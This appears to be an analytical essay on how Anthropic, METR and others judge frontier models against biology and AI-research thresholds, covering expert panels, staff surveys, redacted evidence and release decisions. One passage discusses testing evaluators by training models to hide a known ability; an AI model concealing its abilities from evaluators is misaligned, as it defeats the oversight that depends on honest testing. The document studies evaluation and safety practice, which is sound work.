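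Mowshowitz nevertheless agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, and thought such a modest improvement was unlikely to have pushed it over the threshold. The outside assessment of Mythos 5.1 also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but criticised how heavily that conclusion relied on a few subjective ratings. The dispute is therefore mostly about later models. Mowshowitz expects someone to eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and doubts that these methods will detect it in advance.

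One reason for that doubt is that Anthropic judges each model largely by comparison with the previous one. Mythos 5.1 was a modest improvement on Mythos 5, Opus 5.5 differed modestly from Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.2 was again modestly better. If every step adds 15% to some measure of ability, five steps double it, yet each panel sees only a small change. Anthropic could check for this by having experts grade work from both the newest model and a much older one, without telling them which is which.

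### What experts can see that tests miss

Anthropic uses judgement because automated tests are short, bounded and carefully designed to bring out particular abilities. They can miss a general improvement that makes all biological research easier, as well as obstacles that appear only when people use a model for real research.

Much of what makes laboratory work succeed is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and seldom write down. An experienced biologist may recognise that a step which looks routine on paper usually fails. A test writer has to think of that problem beforehand to include it, whereas an expert can notice it while reading the plan. The reviewers tried many different prompts and compared the results, and so found that the model converged on a single design. A test that graded each answer separately would have given the same design full marks every time.

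Experts can also consider a project as a whole. Suppose a project has 12 steps, all of which have to work. If each step has a 95% chance of success, the whole project succeeds 54% of the time (0.95¹²), compared with 28% if each step has a 90% chance. A test of individual steps would show a difference of only five percentage points, although the first project is almost twice as likely to succeed. In practice, the steps also depend on each other, since a bad choice at the start can ruin everything that follows.

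But experts are not naturally good at this calculation. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a general tendency to overestimate the chance that a long series of events will all happen. In a red-teaming exercise, this bias would make plans look more feasible than they are, so the error would at least be a cautious one.

The outside assessment of Mythos 5.1 raises the more practical problem that panels take a lot of time. As models improve faster and companies have less time before each release, detailed grading by experts may become impractical. The assessment recommends recruiting more experts, developing new automated tests for CB-2, and giving an outside assessor access to the unpublished evidence. SecureBio has already done such an assessment for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

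### How reliable expert judgement is

Researchers who study expert judgement distinguish knowing a subject from knowing how much one knows. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters tend to be well calibrated, partly because they find out the next day whether they were right. Experts on novel biological weapons get no such feedback.

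The closest available check on such judgements is Active Site's laboratory trial. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted beforehand that AI would more than double the share of novices who completed the core tasks, but slightly fewer succeeded with AI than without it. Those predictions were about known techniques and an eight-week trial, whereas a judgement about CB-2 covers new research by a well-funded team over a much longer period.

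Asking more people helps if they make different mistakes. If every expert's error has the same size and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* experts is as accurate as the average of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, six experts are worth 1.7 independent experts and a hundred are worth just under two. Biologists who trained in similar laboratories, read the same papers and used the same flawed helpful-only model could easily share that much error. A larger panel would therefore help most if it included people from different backgrounds and gave them different versions of the model.

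The wording of a question also affects the answer. In a 1982 experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. 18% chose radiation when the researchers gave the results as survival rates, and 44% did when they gave the same results as death rates. Experienced physicians were no less affected than others. A panel asked what a model still gets wrong will likewise produce a list of weaknesses, and might do so for a leading human specialist too. A company could test this by mixing advice from real specialists with the model's and having the panel grade both on the same scale.

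### Delphi rounds and Cooke's weights

Structured elicitation methods are meant to reduce these problems. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts give their estimates and reasons anonymously. An organiser sends everyone a summary, and the experts revise their estimates, usually over two or more rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the reasons can show that two people understood the question differently. If the third chemist had answered a different question from the other two, a second round might have revealed this. But experts may also converge because they dislike being the exception, so agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

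The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed giving more weight to experts who have shown they are well calibrated. The experts first answer questions from their own field whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give a middle estimate, a low value that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, and a high value that they think has a 5% chance of being too low. With 20 questions, about one true answer should fall below a perfectly calibrated expert's low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value.

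Suppose one expert's counts are 2, 8, 9 and 1. A well-calibrated person would do at least this badly by chance about 83% of the time, so the calibration score is 0.83. A second, overconfident expert has counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4, and so a calibration score of about 0.006. Eight of the 20 true answers fell outside this expert's ranges, when only two should have. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, because very wide ranges are likely to contain the true answer but are uninformative. If both experts' ranges are similarly narrow, the first gets almost 140 times as much weight as the second, and the organiser may leave the second out.

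In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke compared this method with a simple average in 33 earlier studies, using some of the known answers to set the weights and the rest to test them. The weighted estimates did better in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combined calibration and precision. That is good evidence for the method where suitable questions exist. For CB-2, the organiser could ask experts to predict the results of unpublished experiments or future uplift trials, but someone who predicts those well might still be wrong about novel weapons.

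Anthropic could not apply Cooke's method to its present ratings, because there is no true value to compare an uplift score of 2 with. It would have to ask experts to estimate quantities that someone could eventually measure. The estimate of 15 working days for Mythos 5.2 comes close, since a team could attempt the same task without the model and record how long it took.

SaferAI's ransomware study used a form of Delphi, but SaferAI is a research organisation and doesn't develop AI models. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes rating scales and individual scores, but no second round, calibration questions or weighting. Companies may use such methods without publishing them.

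## Staff surveys and internal evidence on automated AI research

Anthropic's own AI researchers use each new model in their work. For its AI research threshold, the company has therefore asked its staff what a model can do and examined its own records for signs that research is speeding up. By contrast, it has to recruit outside specialists to judge whether a model could replace biologists.

### The survey on Claude Opus 4.6

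When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous research, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most detailed account of the survey is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which METR sent to Anthropic in April.

The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an "L4", an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Eleven of the 16 respondents chose the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

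Anthropic then messaged the five directly to ask for clarification. It reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but it expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous".

That conclusion was inaccurate. One of the five never directly answered the question again, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR lists the miscounting of this response as a significant issue in its summary of the original review. METR also wrote an updated review on the assumption that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements.

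### METR's objections

The wording of the choices matters more than the missing answer. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked "unlikely" and Anthropic could have reported a unanimous result, even though few people would consider a danger ruled out at 40%. METR recommends adding an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)" or letting people enter any percentage.

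METR also doubts that employees can estimate these chances well. In its own trial, developers misjudged how AI affected their speed. The survey question is even harder, because people have to imagine what a model they have only just started using might do with better tools.

METR considered the other flaws in the survey minor. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 was the safety level at stake), and employees read in the introduction that their answers were a main input for ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Employees who read that wording may have leaned towards the expected answer.

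The follow-up messages went only to people whose answers implied more risk. Suppose 12 of 16 employees think replacement unlikely and four think it likely, but a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Six people then answer "likely", three of them by mistake. Messages to those six would correct the three mistakes, but nobody would contact the person who wrongly answered "unlikely". The final count of "likely" answers would be three, although four people think replacement likely. People may also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure.

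The sample is also small. If the 16 participants were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, five giving such an answer would be compatible with anywhere from 11% to 59% of all researchers doing so. The corrected count looks more conclusive, but it depends on the conversations.

METR had two further objections that a perfect survey would not have removed. First, Anthropic inferred that the risk was low from Opus 4.6's inability to fully automate research, but progress could speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. Second, Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for dangerous research in other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it, such as a comparison of models' performance with experts' in each field.

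METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, mainly because of METR's own evaluations and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating any risky field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other internal data, which helped but were not enough on their own. If METR had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

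Anthropic decided to release the model before it had evidence from the months of public use. Its decision seems to have been right, but the survey did not give it good reason to be confident at the time.

### Replacing researchers and doubling the pace

Anthropic's current threshold is no longer about entry-level jobs but about replacing all its research staff or doubling the pace of AI progress.

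In assessing whether a model could replace its researchers and engineers, Anthropic calls its own day-to-day use of the model the most significant factor. This avoids some problems of the old survey because staff can report how the model handled real work instead of forecasting what it might do with better tools. The result is still a judgement rather than a measurement. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model remained "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers".

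There is little disagreement about this part of the threshold. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a computer can check, but still thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR based this conclusion partly on what Anthropic told it, because at that stage it had access to the model but to only some of the company's internal information.

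The pace of progress is much more contentious. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the policy requires more than a plausible role for AI. Anthropic must compare the current pace with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to speed up progress further. Either an observed or an expected doubling can meet the threshold.

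These conditions concern the whole company, so no test of one model could show whether they are met. The evidence consists of records of code, staff surveys and benchmark trends, each of which measures something different.

### From code to research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote much of it, while the engineer gave directions and reviewed the results. Anthropic added that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and doesn't measure their quality.

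Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the figure implies about research. Kwa defines researcher uplift as how much faster people would have to do everything in their job, without AI, to achieve the same results. The simplest version of the calculation uses a standard economic formula in which research output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking and writing:

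uplift = (increase in code) to the power of (share of time spent coding before AI).

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with coding, the uplift is √8 ≈ 2.8. Code has diminishing returns in this formula, so eight times the code produces far less than eight times the research.

Kwa's estimate of the uplift stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 whether code and other work are easy or hard to substitute for each other. If they are hard to substitute, researchers with fast coding tools will move their time to other tasks. Code output can then rise eightfold only if AI makes coding more than 20 times faster, which frees a lot of time for the rest of the job. If they are easy to substitute, researchers will spend nearly all their time on code, and a fivefold speed-up of coding is enough for the same eightfold rise. The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 when Kwa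 assumes that AI helps less with the most important code. Kwa's central guess is 2.5.

The uplift estimate is weak because it relies on an eightfold rise in lines of code at Anthropic, which may overstate the rise in real output. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If line counts at Anthropic are inflated by a factor of 1.83, Kwa's middle estimate, real output rose only 4.4-fold and the uplift is about 2. Researchers may also be writing programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, or writing more code because it has become fun.

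Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thought Kwa had concluded too much from a single metric. Rush suggested, for example, that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it nearly worthless, so that real output rose by a factor of only about 2.5. Kwa's simplest formula would then give an uplift of 1.6. But AI may also help with more than code. If it made the rest of the job 1.3 times faster, Kwa's original estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

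Making researchers faster speeds up research by a smaller factor, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research rises with researcher uplift to the power of 0.55. An uplift of 2.83 then makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of about 3.5. Rush's figures would make research only 1.3 times as fast. The same records of code are therefore consistent with research moving at nearly double its earlier pace or at well below double.

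### Why people report more speed than value

Workers also report that AI increases their speed more than the value of their work. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked how much longer their tasks would take without AI and, in three ways, how much more valuable AI made their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question.

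Both answers can be true. A researcher with a 40-hour week might spend 30 hours on work that AI doesn't affect and the other ten using AI to make ten data dashboards that would each have taken 20 hours by hand. Without AI, the same tasks would have taken 30 + 10 × 20 = 230 hours, so the researcher can accurately report being almost six times as fast. But if each dashboard is worth only as much as two hours of the usual work, the week produced 30 + 10 × 2 = 50 hours' worth of value, a gain of 25%.

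METR considers the value of work closer to what matters for AI research, but people find it harder to estimate. One question asked how many copies of a worker without AI a team would need to replace that same worker with AI. Another asked how long equally valuable work would take without AI. METR expected higher answers to the first question because several people can't divide work perfectly, but the answers did not clearly show that pattern.

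METR also examined seven people who had given at least two value estimates of tenfold or more. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier trial, or they may have overcorrected.

The sample was far from random, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Still, the survey is a reason to read Anthropic's internal polls carefully. Kwa notes that Anthropic's March 2026 survey found a median self-reported fourfold gain in output. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys compare how long their current tasks take with AI to how long the same tasks would take without it, as in the dashboard example, and so overestimate the gain. It advises companies to ask about value, and to ask managers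 or people who study productivity, not only the workers.

### From research to progress

Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast models improve. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that this depends on both better algorithms and more computing power for training. Using AI to do research speeds up progress on algorithms, but the supply of computing power still grows at roughly its old rate.

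In the earlier example, where algorithms and computing power each improve threefold in a normal year, doubling the pace means an 81-fold combined gain in a year. If computing power still improves threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold (81 ÷ 3), which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would require researchers to work 3² = 9 times as fast. They would also use up the easy ideas sooner and need more help to keep up that pace. Cotra guesses the total speed-up required is about tenfold, which is close to the roughly 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic employees informally report from internal models.

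Kwa's 3.5 and Cotra's 10 differ so much largely because Kwa calculates the uplift needed to double the pace of research, while Cotra calculates the uplift needed to double the pace of overall progress. With Greenblatt's formula, tripling the pace of research would require an uplift of about 7, not far below Cotra's figure.

Cotra considers the match with the employees' 12-fold estimate surprisingly good, but METR's survey suggests that such reports overstate value, which makes the match less persuasive. The code records suggest a smaller effect. On Cotra's assumptions, an uplift of 2.5 would make algorithmic progress √2.5 ≈ 1.6 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. If overall progress has doubled, AI must be helping researchers with much more than writing code, it must have become much more helpful since the spring, or something other than AI must account for part of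 the doubling.

### Estimates on both sides of two

METR's investigation at Anthropic measured progress more directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

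The main public calculation uses Anthropic's capability index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR gives a wider range around two, and would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the acceleration.

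The table shows how far the answer depends on the quantity. All the figures are multiples of the earlier or AI-free level.

| Quantity | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Code merged per person at Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 |
| Speed reported by technical workers, early 2026 | 3 |
| Researcher uplift inferred from Anthropic's code | About 2.5 |
| Value of work reported by technical workers, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 |
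| Pace of research inferred from Anthropic's code | Up to about 1.8 |
| Growth of Anthropic's index scores since October 2025 | 1.9 |
| The same calculation with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

Even the figure of 1.9 doesn't put Anthropic clearly below the threshold of two. Treating the interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives a nearly even chance that the true ratio is above two. Different reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

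Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent progress look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison unfair to it. These explanations have opposite implications for the threshold.

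The choice of baseline could also move the estimate across the threshold. METR compared the current pace of progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI had already sped up progress by 10% in that period, the current pace is 1.9 × 1.1 ≈ 2.1 times what it would be without AI. But the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress without AI. If Anthropic once sustained a pace 20% above the March 2024 to October 2025 average without AI, the ratio is 1.9 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.6.

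METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. AI would then account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the old one. At that share, the total would have to reach 2.25 times the old pace for AI alone to double it. In April, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview referred to an "AI-attributable doubling", which could be read as requiring AI alone to double the pace. The current policy requires only that AI plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and 80% would easily satisfy that.

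Other observers expected much less. *My picture of the present in AI*, published shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that AI had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. Both assessments are older than METR's and relied on less internal evidence, and Anthropic has much stronger models now.

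### The dispute over Mythos 5.2

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR could read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

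METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than two" was true, but it didn't tell readers how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

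On November 9 Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. Zinner reports that the company wrote in the system card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day Anthropic amended the documents for its planned share sale to say it had determined that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

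Mowshowitz objected strongly to the decision in the system card, under a heading that accused Anthropic of gaslighting its readers. Days earlier, METR had estimated a speed-up of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Estimates had risen from 1.5 or more in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later card, and then to 1.9 once METR counted newer internal models, as Mowshowitz had noted two days before. METR had also implied that the evidence it could not publish was stronger than the index. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report, likewise concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

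Anthropic's position is easier to defend if, as Zinner reads them, the system card is about one model and the filing is about the company's future. A company can reasonably believe that its current models have not doubled the pace of progress but that its next ones will. That reading fits an observed ratio slightly below two, but it fits the policy less well, because the threshold concerns the pace of progress and Anthropic meets it as soon as the company expects that pace to double. After that, asking whether Mythos 5.2 itself had met the threshold was of little use.

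Mowshowitz and Cotra may be wrong that the observed pace had already doubled, since the evidence does not show this. But their broader conclusion that Anthropic had reached its threshold matches what the company determined on November 10. Someone who read only the system card would have had the impression that Anthropic had not reached it.

The filing also doesn't contain enough detail to check the determination. Anthropic did not identify the future models, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Allowing a company to act on expectations makes sense, because benchmarks can detect faster research only after the research is done. But it also lets the company decide whether it has met the threshold based on a forecast that nobody else has seen.

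### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Researchers who doubt a published benchmark result can often rerun the test, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat its staff survey or recalculate its pace of progress from the original data. METR came closest, but it reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential details that might help its competitors develop AI faster.

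There is a serious reason for the redactions, since an account of exactly how AI speeds up research could help competitors do the same, which is the danger the threshold is meant to address. But Cotra notes that they cover METR's reasons for believing that AI is driving the acceleration. The threshold requires both that progress has sped up and that AI is the cause, and the public can examine part of the case for the first but hardly any of the case for the second.

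METR writes that much of the redacted material it saw had several plausible explanations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing the material would let other people test those explanations, but they might still not agree on a number.

The conditions for publishing such reviews have varied. For the February risk report, Anthropic could redact or veto METR's review but did neither. METR was also free to tell people that a review was under way, so they would have noticed if the review had never appeared. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary of its tests on Mythos 5.2, although METR approved the final text. In the autumn investigation, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the missing material was important to the findings. This last arrangement is the most informative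 for readers, because they at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

Anthropic also has a financial interest in the results, but it isn't obvious whether it would benefit from passing the threshold. Passing could bring new safety work and attract regulators, but evidence that AI is rapidly improving AI may appeal to investors. METR's report came out while Anthropic was preparing what could become the largest initial share sale ever, according to Chan and Huamani's (2026) Associated Press article, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Zinner found no announcement of the November determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic disclosed it in documents for investors, where leaving out important facts can have legal consequences.

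METR takes no payment for its reviews and is funded by donations. AI companies give it free access to models and computing, which it uses for evaluations and other research, and it needs their cooperation to see internal data. This dependence could make a reviewer cautious, but METR has published sharp criticism of the February survey and the finding that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration.

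The main argument for internal evidence is that only insiders see how a company uses its models. Outsiders test a model for days or weeks, on tasks they have designed, and often only after release. Employees use unreleased models on real research, with far more computing power than most customers could afford. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that the pace of progress hadn't changed apart from a single jump at Mythos Preview, but that the internal models rule this out. The gap between internal and public models can be large. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, notes that Anthropic mentioned in a December post an internal model with an index score of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best public model.

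This is a good argument for using internal evidence, but not for leaving its interpretation to the company, because insiders can also miss an acceleration. Anthropic admitted in a November 2 amendment that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

Some of the missing evidence could be less sensitive than the research itself. After the Opus 4.6 survey, METR recommended tracking algorithmic efficiency and a company's spending on each research input, since both could reveal a change earlier than benchmark scores. In its December post, Anthropic also published figures on its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text during the main phase of training. METR would also like to run its own survey, with identical questions, inside several AI companies. The answers would still be self-reports, but repeating the survey with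 the same people would show whether the gains they forecast matched those they later reported.

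## How release decisions are made when the tests do not settle the matter

When Anthropic published version 3 of its policy in February 2026, it wrote that thresholds had mostly not worked as expected. It had expected clear evidence when a model reached a threshold, which would prompt it to add safeguards and help persuade other companies and governments to do the same. Models had clearly come close to some thresholds, but the company often could not tell whether they had passed them, because the science of evaluation was too immature to provide "dispositive answers".

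Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as an example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results did not show that the risk was high either, and a wet-lab trial had not settled the question. Anthropic could manage this internally by adding safeguards as a precaution, but uncertainty is a weak argument for asking a competitor or a legislature to accept the same burdens.

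### What version 3 changed

Anthropic said it also rewrote the policy because governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and because no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, RAND describes its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

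Anthropic's old policy required a specified level of safeguards, such as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for a model that reached a threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the thresholds but lists two responses to each, one that Anthropic plans whatever its competitors do and one that it recommends to the whole industry. For novel weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request. The industry recommendation is much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Making that argument would probably require security close to RAND's second-highest level.

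Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has or will soon have a model past the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their precautions and wait if necessary. It makes no such promise for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, although it would "strongly consider" pausing. The policy's introduction describes that kind of race as likely enough to prepare for.

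Release decisions now depend largely on risk reports, in which Anthropic must explain how the models' abilities, the possible threats and the safeguards fit together, estimate the remaining risk, and argue that the benefits justify it. Outside review is compulsory only if a model has passed the AI research threshold and the public version of the report omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

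Version 3 also introduced a roadmap of safety goals that Anthropic grades publicly but does not promise to meet. In May 2026, Anthropic moved the target date for the first phase of its ambitious security research from May 15 to September 30 because it had put the staff and money into another goal. Outsiders can see the delay and the reason for it, but the delay does not affect any release.

### Acting before the evidence is in

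Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 protections, although it had not determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required them unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the threshold, and it no longer could. The protections included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block a narrow range of weapons-related requests and answers, and more than 100 security controls. Some of these controls limit how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. Because a model's weights are so large, these limits mean a thief would need a long time to copy them.

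Anthropic reserved the right to remove these protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. Anthropic never removed them, and by February 2026 it had strengthened them. It has since treated its most capable models as having reached CB-1, partly because it treated their predecessors that way. In practice, the trigger is now Anthropic's inability to rule out that a model can significantly help someone make a known weapon, rather than the capability itself. Because the quick tests are saturated, every new frontier model meets that condition, and CB-1 no longer distinguishes between them.

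The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 went further. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that the underlying model, Mythos 5, had not reached CB-2. But Anthropic was "no longer certain" that blocking a narrow set of requests was enough, because the model had become better at real scientific work and well-resourced groups might seek its help. Fable 5 therefore passed most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

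Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 with heavy restrictions on biology rather than hold the whole model back for weeks or months while it refined the filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the launch version blocked almost all biology questions, including many harmless ones about symptoms and test results. An update in August cut the number of diverted requests by about 85%, but Fable 5 still diverted work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it was not usable for professional drug development.

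For AI research, the precaution was a written analysis of the risks from a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. The policy in force in early February 2026 required this analysis once a model passed the research threshold. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed it, but published an analysis anyway to avoid relying only on that judgement. Publishing the analysis was much less burdensome than blocking biology questions, though it did not itself prevent anything.

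OpenAI similarly classified ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. It took the same approach to Astra's hacking ability in August 2026. Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds to start some precautions before a model reaches the level of concern. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and the company responded with more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards, while judging that the model was still below the level of concern. An alert of this kind places no burden on users and gives the company time to prepare, but it doesn't protect anyone if the company has misjudged how far the model is from the level of concern.

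### When a restriction is worth its cost

A company cannot restrict a model because of every danger it can imagine. The standard rule for such decisions is to restrict when

probability of danger × loss if the danger is real > cost of restricting.

The break-even probability is the cost divided by the loss. If the loss would be 50 times the cost, it is 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. At a probability of 1%, every dollar spent on restriction prevents an expected loss of 50 cents. At 10%, it prevents an expected loss of $5. (This assumes that the restriction works perfectly. If it prevented only 80% of the loss, the break-even probability would be 2.5%.)

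Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. To justify an unrestricted release, it needs evidence that lowers this probability below 2%. The odds that the model is dangerous would have to fall from 1:9 to below 1:49, a reduction by a factor of about 5.4.

In the invented cell-culture quiz, 20% of harmless models fail. A failure would be reassuring enough only if less than 3.7% of dangerous models also failed (20% ÷ 5.4), so evaluators would have to bring out the ability in more than 96% of the models that have it. To establish that rate with 95% confidence, they could train models to hide a known ability and have another team look for it, but the team would have to find it about 80 times in a row. A model that fails the quiz is the easier case. Frontier models now pass such tests, which leaves the estimated probability that they are dangerous at 10%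 or slightly above.

The loss and the cost are also uncertain. If the ratio of 50 could be wrong by a factor of three either way, the break-even probability could be anywhere from 0.7% to 6%. Even a company that had established a 3% probability of danger would not know whether to restrict the model.

But a company does not always need such precision. Suppose half of its advisers put the probability of danger at 0.5% and the other half at 8%, and the company trusts both groups equally. The average is 4.25%, which is above the threshold of about 2% implied by a ratio of 50, so the company should restrict the model even though half of its advisers would not. When the possible loss is large, disagreement tends to favour restriction because the higher estimates contribute most to the average. Precise evidence matters most to a company that wants to release a model without restrictions.

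Taken to an extreme, this reasoning would forbid almost everything. If someone describes a catastrophe a million times as harmful as the restriction, a one-in-a-million chance of it is enough to justify restricting, and no test can exclude a chance that small. The rule is useful only if people can agree on roughly plausible losses and probabilities, and in SaferAI's ransomware study, experts disagreed widely even about a familiar crime.

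Better safeguards can resolve some close cases without better tests. The August update to Fable 5's biology filter cut the number of diverted requests to 15% of what it was. If the filter's burden is proportional to that number, and the new version stops the same attacks as the original, a filter that was worth having only if the danger was at least 2% likely would now be worth having at 0.3%.

The company and the public may also disagree about whether a restriction is worthwhile. The company bears most of the cost of a restriction, but most victims of a pandemic would have no connection to the company. If the company would suffer only a tenth of the loss, its loss would be 5 times the cost of the restriction rather than 50 times, and its break-even probability would be 20% rather than 2%. At any probability between 2% and 20%, the restriction is worthwhile for society but not for the company's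 shareholders.

### New wording for CB-2 and AI research

Anthropic reworded two of its main thresholds between the February and August risk reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains the February wording. The CB-2 definition changed on May 26, and the AI research definition changed in April and again on July 8. The August report was the first to apply both new definitions.

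| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CB-2: help from the model | Significantly helps, for example, moderately resourced teams with expert support | Substitutes for scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team can do what would otherwise require a world-leading specialist |
| CB-2: possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| AI research: pace | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automation, and further acceleration seems likely |
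| AI research: replacing staff | Full automation of research mentioned, but not as a separate test | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost |

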